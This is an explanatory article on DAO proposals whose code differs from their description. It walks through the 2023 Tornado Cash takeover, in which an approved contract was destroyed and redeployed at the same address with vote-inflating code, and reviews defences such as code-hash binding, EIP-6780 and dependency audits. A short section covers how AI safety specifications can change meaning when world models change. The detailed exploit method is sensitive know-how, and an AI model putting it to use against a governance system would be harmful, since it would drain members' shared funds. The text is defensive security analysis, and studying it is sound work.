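# Amendment proposals whose code does something other than their description says

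## What voters approve and what the system executes

Some organisations change their rules by approving a proposal that a computer program then carries out. Voters mostly read a description in ordinary language, and the usual procedure does not ensure that the code the program runs matches it. Members of several organisations have approved proposals that looked routine and lost shared funds when the code ran.

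The best-documented cases come from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines a DAO as a blockchain-based system that lets people coordinate and govern themselves through self-executing rules, free of central control. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A DAO keeps its rules and treasury in smart contracts, which are programs stored on that ledger. Members vote with governance tokens, usually one vote per token, and anyone can buy the tokens on the open market, like voting shares in a company. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that DAO treasuries hold more than $30 billion.

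### Description and payload

Members change a DAO by submitting proposals. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, the guide to a widely reused voting contract called Governor, defines a proposal as a sequence of actions with a human-readable description. The actions, or payload, run if the proposal passes. Each action specifies the address of the contract to call, the encoded function call (the "calldata"), and an amount of ETH (the Ethereum blockchain's currency) to send.

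The guide works through a grant. The address is that of a token contract, the calldata encodes a transfer of the grant to the team's wallet, the ETH amount is zero, and the description reads "Proposal #1: Give grant to team". Governor then computes an identifier by hashing the actions and the description together. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes, so nobody can edit the sentence or the list of actions after the vote and still pass the result off as the same proposal. (The code at the address that an action calls is a separate matter, and one attacker exploited exactly that.)

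Hashing doesn't check whether the description matches the calldata, though. If the proposer put his own wallet address in the calldata and kept the sentence about the team, Governor would accept the proposal, count the votes and make the transfer in the same way. A voter who looked at the calldata would see a long run of hexadecimal digits.

### Propose, vote, wait, execute

In the guide's configuration, voting opens a day after submission and lasts a week. The proposal passes if votes in favour outnumber votes against and enough tokens take part, usually at least 4% of the total supply. Many holders assign their votes to a delegate instead of voting themselves. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, only about 5% of all tokens took part in an average vote.

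A proposal that passes goes into a timelock, a contract that enforces a wait before anyone can execute it. OpenZeppelin recommends the wait so that users who dislike a decision can take their money out first. The wait is also the last chance to catch a bad payload. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, describes how the exchange Binance flagged a suspicious proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect. The proposal targeted a treasury of about $1.2 million.

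Many DAOs give themselves less time than that, or none. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries, selected using May 2024 data. Half of them vote on the blockchain, where the contracts execute whatever passes. Nine of those 24 have no waiting period, and the other fifteen wait between one and three days. Eleven of the 24 give a person or group the power to veto, which helps only if the veto holder is attentive. Yuan Finance's vetoer, for example, let a malicious proposal through.

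The other 24 DAOs vote off the blockchain, on a website called Snapshot, and almost all rely on a small group with a shared wallet to carry out the result. The group can stop a harmful proposal by declining to execute it, but members have to trust the group not to decline harmless ones.

MakerDAO, a large lending project since renamed Sky, makes the choice of code more explicit. Its developers write each change as a "spell", which MakerDAO's *Governance Module* describes as a contract that performs one action, or one indivisible series of actions, only once. According to ChainSecurity's *Sky Protego Audit*, a developer deploys the spell, token holders vote for it, the winning spell schedules itself, and the wait begins. Formally, the holders vote for the address of a program, but they read a web page. The page for MakerDAO's *Increase GSM Pause Delay, Increase Spark MetaMorpho Vault Maximum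 Debt Ceiling* (2024) listed the actions that would follow in plain bullet points, the first of which would lengthen the wait before future changes to 30 hours.

### What counts as a mismatch

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give the problem a formal definition. Let *d* be the description and *p* the payload. Running *p* produces an execution trace, ψ(*p*), which is the record of the calls the payload makes and the state it changes. Let φ(*d*) be the behaviour that a voter would expect after reading *d*. A test called Cons compares the two, and a mismatch exists when

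Cons(φ(*d*), ψ(*p*)) = False.

The main example is a proposal in a DAO called Pepe Cash. Its description presented a routine redistribution that would send 4.026 trillion tokens, two-thirds of one wallet's holdings, to a named marketing wallet. The trace showed a single transfer of about 12.6 trillion tokens to an address that the proposer controlled, so neither the amount nor the recipient matched the description.

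Most cases are harder than that, because neither φ nor ψ is as well defined as the notation suggests. No formula yields φ(*d*). Cai and colleagues appeal to what a reasonable member of the community would infer, but two careful readers can infer different things from a vague paragraph. The trace depends on the state of the blockchain at execution as well as on the payload. OpenZeppelin warns developers that balances and access permissions may change between a proposal's creation and its execution, through other proposals or outsiders' actions. A payload that matches its description during the vote can therefore stop matching it before it runs.

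A reviewer also needs to compare the description and the execution in both directions. As Cai and colleagues word it, the test holds when the trace entails the expected behaviour. Read literally, that would let through a payload that pays the team its grant and then empties the treasury, since the grant does get paid. Their detection software instead checks whether the description supports each executed action. That catches the extra transfer but would miss a grant that the description mentions and the payload never pays.

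The concern depends on voters deciding from the description and the summary on their screen and seldom decoding the payload. Cai and colleagues assume they do, with some support from earlier work on participation, but infer this more than they measure it. The Pepe Cash case is at least consistent with the assumption. The description gave a specific wallet and amount, which anyone who decoded the calldata could have compared with it, and the proposal passed.

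An attacker with enough votes does not need a false description. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on governance tokens and passed a vote to take over two applications holding $9.5 million. At Compound, a lending project, opponents objected loudly to a proposal in July 2024, having already defeated two earlier versions. Pahari and colleagues found that it passed anyway because 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Comparing the proposal's text with its code would not have helped, because the opponents already knew what they were opposing.

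### Five places where the gap can open

| Where the gap opens | Example |
|---|---|
| The description misstates the payload | YAM, July 2022: the text was about returning rewards to the DAO; the payload transferred control of the governance contract to the attacker |
| Someone replaces the code after approval | Tornado Cash, May 2023: the attacker destroyed the approved contract and put other code in its place |
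| The screen shows something other than the payload | Tally, 2021: a voting website turned votes "against" into votes "for" |
| Harmless-looking text changes meaning through its context | Invented case: an amendment widens the definition of "emergency", and an older rule lets officers skip the vote in an emergency |
| The effect waits for a later condition | A payload sets the size of a transfer from a market price at the moment of execution |

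Misstatement is the simplest of these and has the longest record. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt on YAM in which the attacker reused the description of a previous proposal. In April 2022, a proposal presented as a donation to Ukraine took the assets of the DAO behind Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar-linked currency. Beanstalk is a weaker example than it looks, because the false description cannot have won the vote. At most, it kept people from looking closely beforehand. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion within a single transaction, which gave him a two-thirds majority, and then used an emergency function to execute the proposal at once.

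The Tally bug affected ballots rather than payloads, but the weakness is the same. When users clicked "against", the website gave them a transaction to sign that recorded a vote in favour. The bug lasted from 30 April to 19 August 2021 because the website did not show the transaction's contents in an easily readable form. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that it changed an outcome. A preview of a proposal's effects can also mislead voters. Cai and colleagues point out that the proposer supplies the simulated result on Tally, so a voter cannot confirm that it came from the payload that will run.

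The last two lines of the table are hypothetical. A reviewer can already find the problem with "emergency" by reading the rest of the rules, but can't know a future price and can only check what the payload would do across the range of prices that might occur.

### Specifications for AI systems

People also write and amend rules for AI systems. A specification is the agreed statement, in ordinary language or formal logic, of what an AI system must and must not do. Amending it changes what the system may do.

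The formal version is clearest in the framework of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The specification is supposed to encode how much risk a society will accept, and Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally settle that. So here too, a group may approve a text whose practical effect depends on technical components that most of its members will not inspect.

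The specification is expressed in terms of the world model, so changing the model can change what the specification permits without any edit to its text. Suppose the rule is that the system must keep the probability of injuring someone below some limit. If engineers install a new world model that rates a certain manoeuvre as less dangerous, the verifier may certify behaviour that it would previously have rejected, even though the wording of the rule is the same. The framework also allows specifications that use a trained neural network to determine whether a hard-to-define concept such as "harm" applies. Retraining that network also changes what the rule covers without changing its wording. This is the "emergency" problem from the table, with a definition that nobody can read line by line.

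Such changes matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government programme that funds this kind of verification, Ammann expects that once AI agents produce proofs in bulk, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit. The plan also calls for storing specifications in a form that supports version control, because teams will keep revising them.

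### Deception and honest error

A wrong address in a grant proposal looks the same whether the proposer mistyped it or planted it. Feichtinger and colleagues note that mismatches arise both by accident and on purpose. Carelessness seems to be the more common cause, since Cai and colleagues found 69 proposals with clear malicious intent and 475 that they class as merely irresponsible. The payload should not run in either case, but what the reviewer should expect next depends on the cause.

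A careless proposer will normally withdraw the proposal, correct it and resubmit it. It then makes sense to check whatever else they produced with the same template or tool for the same mistake. The Tally bug affected vote after vote for months because one piece of software built all the transactions.

If a reviewer objects that the description does not mention a transfer of ownership, a deceptive proposer will adapt. Cai and colleagues show that the proposer need only add a vague sentence to the effect that "management responsibilities may be adjusted as needed", which a lenient reader could take as covering the transfer. Attackers also test how closely anyone is watching. In 2023, an attacker filed more than 20 junk proposals over two months at Synthetify, a project on the Solana blockchain, saw that nobody else voted on any of them, and then submitted one that withdrew the DAO's funds.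 Ma and colleagues put the loss at $230,000.

Attackers also imitate earlier proposals to seem credible, as they did at Pepe Cash, YAM and Tornado Cash. At Pepe Cash and Tornado Cash, members had already approved the proposal being imitated. Familiar wording tends to make reviewers relax, but after these three cases it should prompt them to read the payload first.

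## The Tornado Cash takeover of May 2023, step by step

The Tornado Cash attacker copied both the wording and the code of an earlier proposal. A member who read the code before voting would have seen that it matched the description, except for one small extra function. A week after the proposal appeared, different code ran from the same address and gave the attacker control of the DAO. The technique relied on Ethereum's self-destruct instruction and no longer works there because Ethereum changed that instruction in 2024.

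### What the DAO controlled

Tornado Cash is a mixer. Users deposit cryptocurrency into a shared pool from one address and withdraw it to another, and outsiders cannot easily link the two. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 over money laundering. No vote could alter the main pools, because their contracts have no owner and no upgrade mechanism. The DAO governed most of the system around them: the treasury, the staking rewards, the router that forwards deposits and withdrawals, and the registry of relayers, who submit withdrawals for users for a fee.

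Members voted with a token called TORN, which they first had to lock in the governance contract's vault. Tornado Cash's *Governance* (2023) describes the rules as of that February. Anyone with 1,000 TORN could submit a proposal. Voting lasted five days and required a turnout of 25,000 TORN. After a two-day timelock, anyone had three days to execute a proposal that passed.

A proposal was a smart contract, much like a MakerDAO spell. The proposer deployed it and gave its address to the governance contract along with a description. The project required "verified" source code, meaning that a public site such as Etherscan had confirmed that the source matched the program at that address. In an older version of the guide, also titled *Governance*, the project asked voters to read the source and check it against the forum post, or to find someone they trusted to do so. Although this advice was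 sound, following it would not have been enough to prevent this takeover.

### An old proposal with one new function

*TornadoCash Governance Takeover*, by the security company Coinspect, reconstructs the attack from blockchain records. The attacker used two accounts. With one, the attacker withdrew 10 ETH from Tornado Cash, bought 1,017 TORN, just over the threshold for submitting a proposal, and submitted Proposal 20. If the attacker held no other TORN, other members must have supplied at least 24,000 of the votes the proposal needed, so the description probably helped to win the vote.

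According to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, the proposal's stated purpose was to penalise relayers who had cheated, using the same logic as a proposal that had already passed. Coinspect identifies that earlier proposal as Proposal 16.

*Tornado Cash DAO Incident分析与POC* (Chiu, 2025) reprints the proposal's source code. The function that the governance contract was due to run lists four relayers, adds up the TORN they had staked, sets each balance to zero and moves the total to the governance contract. This matches the proposal's description. The added function, `emergencyStop`, contains a single instruction, `selfdestruct`, which deletes a contract from the blockchain. Only the proposal's owner could call `emergencyStop`, and the owner was the attacker-controlled contract that had deployed the proposal.

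A trusting reader could have taken the self-destruct function for a safety measure that cancelled the proposal, because the governance contract would not execute a proposal if there was no contract at its address. Nothing in the source code indicated that another contract could later be deployed at that address.

Meanwhile, the attacker used their other account to create about 100 more, and locked zero TORN in the vault from each. Members noticed and worried that someone was probing the system. According to Rekt, they dismissed it as a failed attempt when nothing came of it.

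HackerNoon's *Inside the Governance Hack of Tornado Cash* dates the hack to 13 May, a week earlier than most other accounts. That is probably the day the attacker submitted the proposal, since the code ran on 20 May, after five days of voting and a two-day wait.

### How one address came to hold two programs

Ethereum computes a new contract's address from a few inputs, and it has two instructions for creating contracts that use different ones:

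- CREATE: address = last 20 bytes of hash(creator's address, creator's counter)
- CREATE2: address = last 20 bytes of hash(0xFF, creator's address, salt, hash of creation code)

The counter, or nonce, starts at 1 for a new contract and rises by one each time that contract creates another. The salt is any value the creator picks. The creation code is the program that sets up the new contract, and 0xFF is a constant that keeps the two formulas from producing the same address.

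Neither instruction seems to let anyone replace a program, as the auditing company Composable Security explains. CREATE ignores the new contract's code, but the creator's counter has moved on by the second deployment, so the address comes out different. CREATE2 ignores the counter, but new creation code changes the address. The attacker got round both limits by chaining three contracts:

```
Before the vote:   Factory --CREATE2--> Deployer --CREATE--> Proposal (penalises relayers)
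After the vote:    Factory              [destroyed]          [destroyed]
Before execution:  Factory --CREATE2--> Deployer --CREATE--> Proposal (credits the attacker)
```

1. The factory created the deployer with CREATE2.
2. The deployer, with its counter at 1, created the proposal contract with CREATE. Its counter rose to 2.
3. Once members had approved the proposal, the attacker triggered the emergency functions and destroyed both the proposal and the deployer. Destruction erased the deployer's counter along with its code.
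4. The factory ran CREATE2 again with the same salt and the same creation code. The deployer reappeared at its old address with its counter back at 1.
5. The deployer ran CREATE again. The creator's address and counter were the same as the first time, so the new contract landed at the approved address, with different code.

Step 3 had to come before step 4 because CREATE2 cannot deploy to an address that already holds code, as Ma and colleagues note. Step 5 also depended on an unchanged deployer producing two different proposals, which was possible because the attacker still controlled the factory that determined which program the deployer installed.

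The attacker could have replaced the proposal's code using CREATE2 alone, since creation code that fetches the final program from elsewhere can stay the same while the program changes. Rekt quotes Yajin Zhou, of the security company BlockSec, as saying the attacker might have avoided this because a proposal that was deployed with CREATE2 and could also destroy itself would have raised a flag. Instead, the attacker used CREATE2 to create the deployer, which then created the proposal contract with an ordinary CREATE.

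### What the replacement did

The governance contract's `execute` function checked that the proposal had passed, that the waiting period was over, and that a contract existed at the proposal's address. It did not check that the contract still held the code members had approved. It then ran the code at that address with an instruction called `delegatecall`.

`delegatecall` runs another contract's code as if it were part of the calling contract, so that code has the caller's permissions and can write directly to the caller's stored data. An ordinary call runs the code with the other contract's own permissions and data. Legitimate proposals relied on `delegatecall` because only the governance contract had permission to cancel a relayer's balance. The replacement code used it to change the vault's record of how much each account had locked, crediting each of the prepared accounts with 10,000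 TORN. Coinspect found that the attack would have worked without the zero deposits made the week before.

Samczsun, a researcher at the investment firm Paradigm, timed the takeover at 07:25:11 UTC on 20 May. In a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Unknown attackers seize control of Tornado Cash governance*, he counted 1.2 million new votes for the attacker against about 700,000 legitimate ones. Nearly every later report repeats those figures, though a few give the legitimate votes as 70,000, which looks like a dropped zero. Coinspect's count of 100 accounts would give 1 million new votes, also a majority.

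The false balances also let the attacker withdraw real tokens. The attacker used the prepared accounts to unlock TORN from the vault, which paid it out of other members' deposits. These withdrawals began at once, and a new proposal would have taken a week, so The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) cannot be right that the attacker passed further proposals to get these tokens.

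### How much the attacker took

Chiu puts the theft at about 473,000 TORN, while most other reports put it at 483,000. The difference is probably one early withdrawal. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) describes how the attacker withdrew 10,000 TORN and sold it for $25,600 before draining the rest. The larger figure also matches ForkLog's itemised count of 379,300 TORN sold, 6,000 sent to an exchange and 97,700 still held.

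Reports of the money range from $680,000 to $3.5 million because they measure different things. The high figures are the tokens' value at market prices. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, gives $2,173,500, or 483,000 TORN at $4.50 each. DL News' *‘Not over yet’: Tornado Cash attack rages on with $1m in jeopardy* calculates the tokens might have fetched $3.5 million at the previous day's peak. Nobody could have sold that many tokens at those prices. TORN fell from $7.30 to $3.75 within a day, and the attacker's first 379,300 tokens brought in only 375 ETH, or about $1.80 each.

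The lower figures count actual sales, and they rise with the date of the report. The 375 ETH was worth $680,000. A little later, Rekt reported 430 ETH, or roughly $750,000, and OpenZeppelin (2023) gives the same dollar amount. By 27 May, The Block was reporting a figure of 485 ETH from the analytics company Nansen, worth $890,000, with 39,000 TORN unsold. In *Hacker who drained more than $1 million from Tornado Cash offers control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023), a co-founder of the auditing company CertiK gave a higher number, with about 470,000 TORN sold and 572 ETH sent through the mixer, or about $1.05 million at The Block's exchange rate. The Nansen and CertiK counts do not quite agree, and deposits into a mixer need not equal the proceeds of a sale, but a profit of between $0.9 million and $1.05 million seems the best estimate.

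### What was in reach

The attacker could not access the main pools, which held about $275 million, but could reach Tornado Cash Nova, a smaller version on the Gnosis Chain blockchain, because the DAO could upgrade it. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* puts Nova's holdings at roughly 500 ETH, or $900,000. Upgrading Nova took seven days, so depositors had time to withdraw.

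The attacker could also have disabled the router, altered it to divert users' funds, or changed the record that points tornadocash.eth to the project's website. A false website could have sent new deposits to the attacker without any change to the pools, so the pools' immutability protected existing deposits better than new ones.

A developer known as Theo told DL News that the attacker could have done almost anything with the first execution, since that code already had the governance contract's powers. After that, each step required a new proposal, which everyone could see a week in advance.

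### The proposal that handed control back

On 21 May, the attacker posted another proposal, which Unchained identifies as Proposal 21, to set the invented balances back to zero. Members had reason to be wary. Kieran Mesquita, an Ethereum developer, told DL News that nobody should assume control would return until they saw it happen. Members' opinions made little difference, however, because the attacker could outvote them.

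The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. Unchained points out that the attacker voted for it with the self-assigned votes. These may have been nearly all of the votes, so the result is weak evidence of community support. If the attacker credited 100 accounts with 10,000 TORN each and withdrew 483,000, exactly 517,000 would remain. Blockworks reported a total just above 517,000 while voting was still open, so hardly anyone seems to have voted after that. The match is a reason to prefer Coinspect's figure of 1 million self-assigned votes to the usual 1.2 million.

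It is less certain when, or even whether, the proposal ran, but it very probably did in the last days of May. On 27 May, The Block expected it to run a day later. Under the published rules, it could have run from 28 May and would have expired on 31 May. ForkLog states that holders regained control after the proposal was implemented but gives no date, and RareSkills' *How Tornado Cash Works (Line by Line for Devs)* also says that the attacker handed control back. The DAO's later work fits with this, as *Governance upgrade to patch exploit*, the documentation for Proposal 22, describes a change to protect the voting process against replaceable contracts.

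Nobody has established why the attacker gave control back. Unchained reports a theory that the attacker made the offer to raise the price of the remaining tokens. TORN rose 10% after the proposal appeared, according to CoinDesk (2023). The sales figures are compatible with the theory. The attacker seems to have sold some 60,000 TORN between the 375 ETH of 21 May and Nansen's 485 ETH, at more than $3 each, well above the $1.80 of the first sales. But the price might have recovered from its low anyway, and someone who had already taken the tokens had little further use for the DAO.

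### What a reader could have seen before the vote

The description invited a comparison with the earlier proposal, and anyone who compared the two sources would have found `emergencyStop` only in the new one. They could then have asked why a proposal that ran once, and only after a vote, should have a private off switch. Rosenthal (2023), in *Be Careful What You Vote For*, quotes the warning samczsun drew from the case, that anyone relying on verified source code to stay the same should make sure the contract cannot self-destruct.

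The deployment history was also public, though fewer people would have thought to check it. Etherscan's verification covers the code at an address but not the contracts that deployed it. Ma and colleagues describe a search that traces a contract back through the chain of contracts that created it, checking each one for CREATE2 and any means of self-destruction. They designed the search for DAO governance contracts and found one whose developer could rewrite the rules this way. Applied to Proposal 20, it would have led to a deployer that could destroy itself and that CREATE2 could recreate.

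Few DAOs had assigned anyone to review proposal code. CertiK's co-founder told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he thought proposals needed audits but that the industry had no such practice. He conceded that auditing every proposal would be slow and expensive.

An auditor who did all of this would have had good grounds to reject Proposal 20, but could not have predicted what it would eventually do. The approved code did not include the 10,000 TORN credits, and anyone who ran it during the vote would have seen four relayers lose their stakes. CREATE does not use the new program's code to calculate its address, so the attacker could have written the replacement after members voted.

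## Fix exactly which code is being approved

Reviewing a proposal's code is useful only if the same code runs later. A DAO's approval should therefore identify the program by its content as well as its address. MakerDAO was doing this in 2020, three years before the Tornado Cash takeover.

### How MakerDAO ties an approval to the code

MakerDAO's timelock is a contract called DSPause. Reflexer, a project that adapted MakerDAO's governance contracts and gave their functions plainer names, documents the design in detail. In Reflexer's *DSPause*, a scheduled action has four parts: the address of the contract to run (`usr`), the expected hash of the code at that address, the parameters to pass to it, and the earliest time it may run. The action's identifier is a hash of all four:

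```
id = keccak256(abi.encode(usr, codeHash, parameters, earliestExecutionTime))
```

Keccak256 is Ethereum's standard hash function, and `abi.encode` packs the four values into one string of bytes. MakerDAO calls the code hash `tag`, according to Reflexer's *Governance Contracts Naming Transition*.

Once the scheduled time arrives, anyone can trigger the action by supplying the four values again. DSPause recomputes the identifier and checks that it is among the scheduled actions. It also uses the EXTCODEHASH instruction to read the hash of the code currently at the address, and stops if this differs from the expected hash. Because the time is part of the identifier, nobody can run the action early by supplying a different time.

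Suppose Tornado Cash had used this scheme and recorded the code hash when the attacker submitted Proposal 20. Call the hash of the harmless program A and the hash of its replacement B. On 20 May, the attacker could have tried to execute the proposal with either hash:

- With A, the identifier matches the scheduled action, but the code now at the address has hash B, so execution stops.
- With B, the hash matches the code, but nobody ever scheduled an action whose identifier includes B.

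To pass both checks, the attacker would have needed two different programs with the same Keccak hash, and nobody has a practical way to produce those. The only program they could have run from that address was the one that penalised four relayers.

A hash protects the code only from the moment the system records it. MakerDAO's voters choose the address of a spell, and the winning spell then gives DSPause the action and its hash, so the protection starts at scheduling. Before Ethereum restricted self-destruction, a proposer able to replace the spell itself between the vote and the scheduling could have made it schedule something else. A DAO can cover the whole period by recording the hash at submission, before anyone starts reading the code.

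DSPause also runs each action from a separate contract with its own storage, so the action can't directly overwrite the timelock's records. Tornado Cash didn't separate storage this way, which let the attacker create false balances. Separate storage only limits the damage, though, because a bad action still has every permission the system grants to the contract running it.

### What Governor and Tezos hash instead

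OpenZeppelin's Governor computes a proposal's identifier from its actions and description, but not from the code at the addresses those actions call. As OpenZeppelin documents, the identifier also leaves out the blockchain and the Governor contract's address, so the same proposal submitted on two chains has the same identifier, even if the target addresses hold different code.

DSPause's identifier covers the code but not any description, and Reflexer's version has a function for attaching a description to an action that is already scheduled.

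How much Governor's omission matters depends on the proposal. If the payload calls the transfer function of a well-known token contract, nearly everything a reviewer needs is in the calldata, which the identifier covers. If it calls `execute()` on a contract that the proposer deployed for that proposal, the substance is in the contract's code, which the identifier doesn't cover. A DAO could add the missing check by making the first action a call to a small, fixed contract that compares the target's code hash with an expected value. If they differ, the call fails, and so does the whole batch.

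Tezos is a blockchain whose members vote on its core rules, the protocol. *The Amendment (and Voting) Process* describes how a Tezos delegate proposes a new protocol by submitting a hash of its source files, which the other delegates then vote on. They are therefore approving the same source code that a programmer would read. An Ethereum code hash covers only the compiled program, so a reviewer also needs source code that has been verified to compile to that program.

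A hash does not guarantee that anyone has published the files, or that they work. If delegates voted in a protocol that did not compile, activation would fail on every node (a computer that runs the blockchain) and the chain would get stuck. The standard Tezos software makes the first proposer's node compile the protocol before submission. But proposers can use other software, so Tezos advises voters to check for themselves that the source is available and valid.

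### How the program behind an address can still change

In March 2024, Ethereum's Dencun upgrade closed the route used against Tornado Cash. The upgrade included Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) 6780, which restricts the self-destruct instruction. A contract that uses the instruction still sends away its ETH, but it keeps its code and storage unless it was created in the same transaction. Buterin (2024) explains in *Next steps in the Purge* that a contract with code at the start of a transaction or block is now guaranteed to have the same code at the end. An attacker can therefore no longer show voters one contract, then delete it and deploy another at the same address.

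A proposal that points to an address with no code during the vote is still a risk, because the proposer can deploy code there later. A governance contract should reject such a proposal unless it has recorded the hash of the code that will be deployed.

The change affected few projects. Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023), a study for the Ethereum Foundation, counted 549,263 uses of the instruction over about 2.2 million blocks. It found only 735 cases in which someone destroyed a contract in one transaction and recreated it at the same address in a later one. Most of the addresses where this happened more than once seemed to belong to trading bots.

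Some developers objected anyway in the *EIP-6780* discussion thread. One wrote that their project's contracts had no upgrade mechanism and would lock users' funds. Another complained that the same code would behave differently on different Ethereum-compatible blockchains.

Each chain adopts Ethereum's changes on its own schedule. Avalanche activated the restriction in a later upgrade, which Jalali and Onur describe in *ACP-131*. TRON did not activate it until 10 April 2026, according to Tronscan's *Parameters & Proposals*. Ethereum Classic's *ECIP 1130* was still a proposal in July 2026. The Tornado Cash method should still work on any chain that supports CREATE2 and has not adopted the restriction, so a DAO with contracts on several chains has to check each one.

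The method also seems rare elsewhere. In *Proposal*, the request to activate the change on TRON, yanghang8612 reports 957,324 internal transactions involving self-destruction in 2025, up to 17 October. All but eight destroyed a contract in the transaction that created it, and nobody reused the addresses of the other eight contracts.

**Accounts that can switch their code.** Since May 2025, Ethereum has had another way to switch programs. Ordinary accounts, which people control with a private key, used to hold no code. The key holder can now make such an account run the code of an existing contract, and can switch it to a different contract later. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the account's code becomes a 23-byte pointer, made up of a fixed prefix and the address of the contract to run. Calls to the account and `delegatecall` both follow the pointer.

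An attacker could repeat the Tornado Cash swap without destroying anything if the governance contract checks only whether some code exists at the proposal's address, as Tornado Cash's did in 2023. The attacker would submit the address of their own account, pointed at a harmless contract, and repoint it after the vote. A reviewer who looked up the address would see an ordinary account with a pointer, which should be reason enough to reject the proposal.

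A check like the one in DSPause would also catch the switch. EXTCODEHASH reads the pointer itself, so repointing the account changes the hash. Buterin and colleagues chose this so that an account could not temporarily take on a trusted contract's hash. In the *EIP-7702* discussion thread, a participant identified a contract that checked custodians by their code hash, which an attacker could have exploited in this way to pass as a valid custodian.

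**Proxies.** A code hash covers a contract's program but not its stored data, and many contracts keep the address of their real program in stored data. *UPC Sentinel* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. Users call a proxy contract, which holds the data and passes each call by `delegatecall` to an implementation contract that holds the program. To upgrade, the owner deploys a new implementation and changes the address stored in the proxy. The proxy's own code doesn't change, so its hash stays the same.

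A payload might deposit part of a treasury in a lending contract that is a proxy. If the proxy's owner points it to a program that keeps every deposit after the review, the treasury loses that money at execution, even though the payload's hash, the proxy's address and the proxy's hash all match what reviewers recorded.

| Change after approval | Address | Code hash at that address |
|---|---|---|
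| The owner destroys a contract and recreates it with other code (chains without EIP-6780) | Same | Changes |
| The key holder repoints an account under EIP-7702 | Same | Changes |
| The owner repoints a proxy | Same | Same |
| Someone changes a setting that the contract reads from stored data | Same | Same |

Restricting self-destruction may even have made some upgrades harder to detect by hash. *BEP 344*, the corresponding change on BNB Chain, recommends proxies to developers who used to redeploy contracts at the same address. Unlike redeployment, pointing a proxy at new code doesn't change the proxy's code hash.

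### List what the payload depends on

To find these cases, a reviewer has to look beyond the payload to every contract it uses:

1. Take the target address, code hash and parameters from the record that the timelock made when it scheduled the action.
2. List every address in the payload's code and parameters, and every address that the payload looks up in stored data when it runs.
3. Record the code hash at each address and mark whether its behaviour can change. Look for a proxy, an EIP-7702 pointer, or a stored address or setting that someone can edit. On a chain without EIP-6780, also search the whole chain of deployers for CREATE2, as Dedaub recommends.
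4. Add the contract behind each proxy or pointer, and any contracts that it calls in turn. Repeat step 3 until no new addresses appear.
5. For each contract that can change, note who can change it and how much notice they must give. Check its current program and settings again just before execution.

The first step is to avoid relying on the details that a proposal's own code returns. A MakerDAO spell has functions called `action`, `tag`, `sig` and `eta`, which are supposed to return the details of the action it has scheduled, but the spell's author writes these functions and can make them return false values. MakerDAO's *Protego* (2023), the documentation for a tool that cancels scheduled actions, tells users always to assume these values are wrong and to read the real ones from the log of DSPause's scheduling function. A reviewer who trusted `action` could spend the whole waiting period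 studying a harmless contract that would never run. Someone who tried to cancel the action using the false values would compute the wrong identifier and leave the real action in place.

For the second step, *Auditing Executive Spells*, a guide for MakerDAO reviewers, recommends checking every address in a spell against the project's published list. This catches an unfamiliar contract that has been substituted for an official one, but published lists can be incomplete. Jin, Liu and Monperrus (2025), in *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum*, compared the official documentation of two large projects with the calls their contracts had made. Uniswap, an exchange, had left out 18 of its 52 contracts in the sample, and Lido, which pools users' ETH to earn rewards, had left out 25 of 78. The Uniswap omissions were mainly trading pools and utility contracts with public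 source code, so they look like untidy record-keeping, but a reviewer working only from the official list would still have missed them.

The number of contracts to check is usually manageable. Jin and colleagues found that the median contract transaction in 2024 involved four contracts, up from two in 2015. About 4% involved more than ten, and the largest involved 1,004. A governance payload that changes many settings at once probably involves more than the median.

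Many widely used contracts can be changed. Four of the ten contracts that others most often ran through `delegatecall` in 2024 were implementations behind token proxies. Maintainers had already upgraded three of those tokens: USDC three times, eETH four times and stETH once. A DAO that refused every payload with a changeable dependency could not make a simple payment in USDC, a widely held dollar-linked currency. It makes more sense to accept some of these dependencies knowingly and to refuse contracts that the proposer, or someone unknown, can change without notice.

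Software can do part of the marking. The tool that Ebrahimi and colleagues built works on compiled code, so it can check contracts with no published source, which are the majority. It searches a contract's past transactions for calls passed on to a matching function elsewhere, then looks in the decompiled code for a way to change the destination. It also follows dependencies of dependencies, since the upgrade mechanism may be several contracts away. The tool was 99% accurate on one test set. On another, it found 99.3% of the upgradeable proxies and flagged nothing else.

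However, the tool only detects proxies that someone has already used. A proxy that an attacker deploys for a single proposal may have no history to search, so reviewers should read any new contract themselves.

MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023), which proposed an emergency fix that March, gives an example of this kind of marking. It identifies an upgradeable contract with permission to act on the Vat, the system's central ledger. Someone could have upgraded that contract after a shutdown to steal collateral. The page also lists a second upgradeable contract, which would have had no direct role in such a theft but had permission to upgrade the first. A reviewer who checked only the contracts with access to the ledger would have missed the second one.

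### The dark spell: approving code that nobody may read yet

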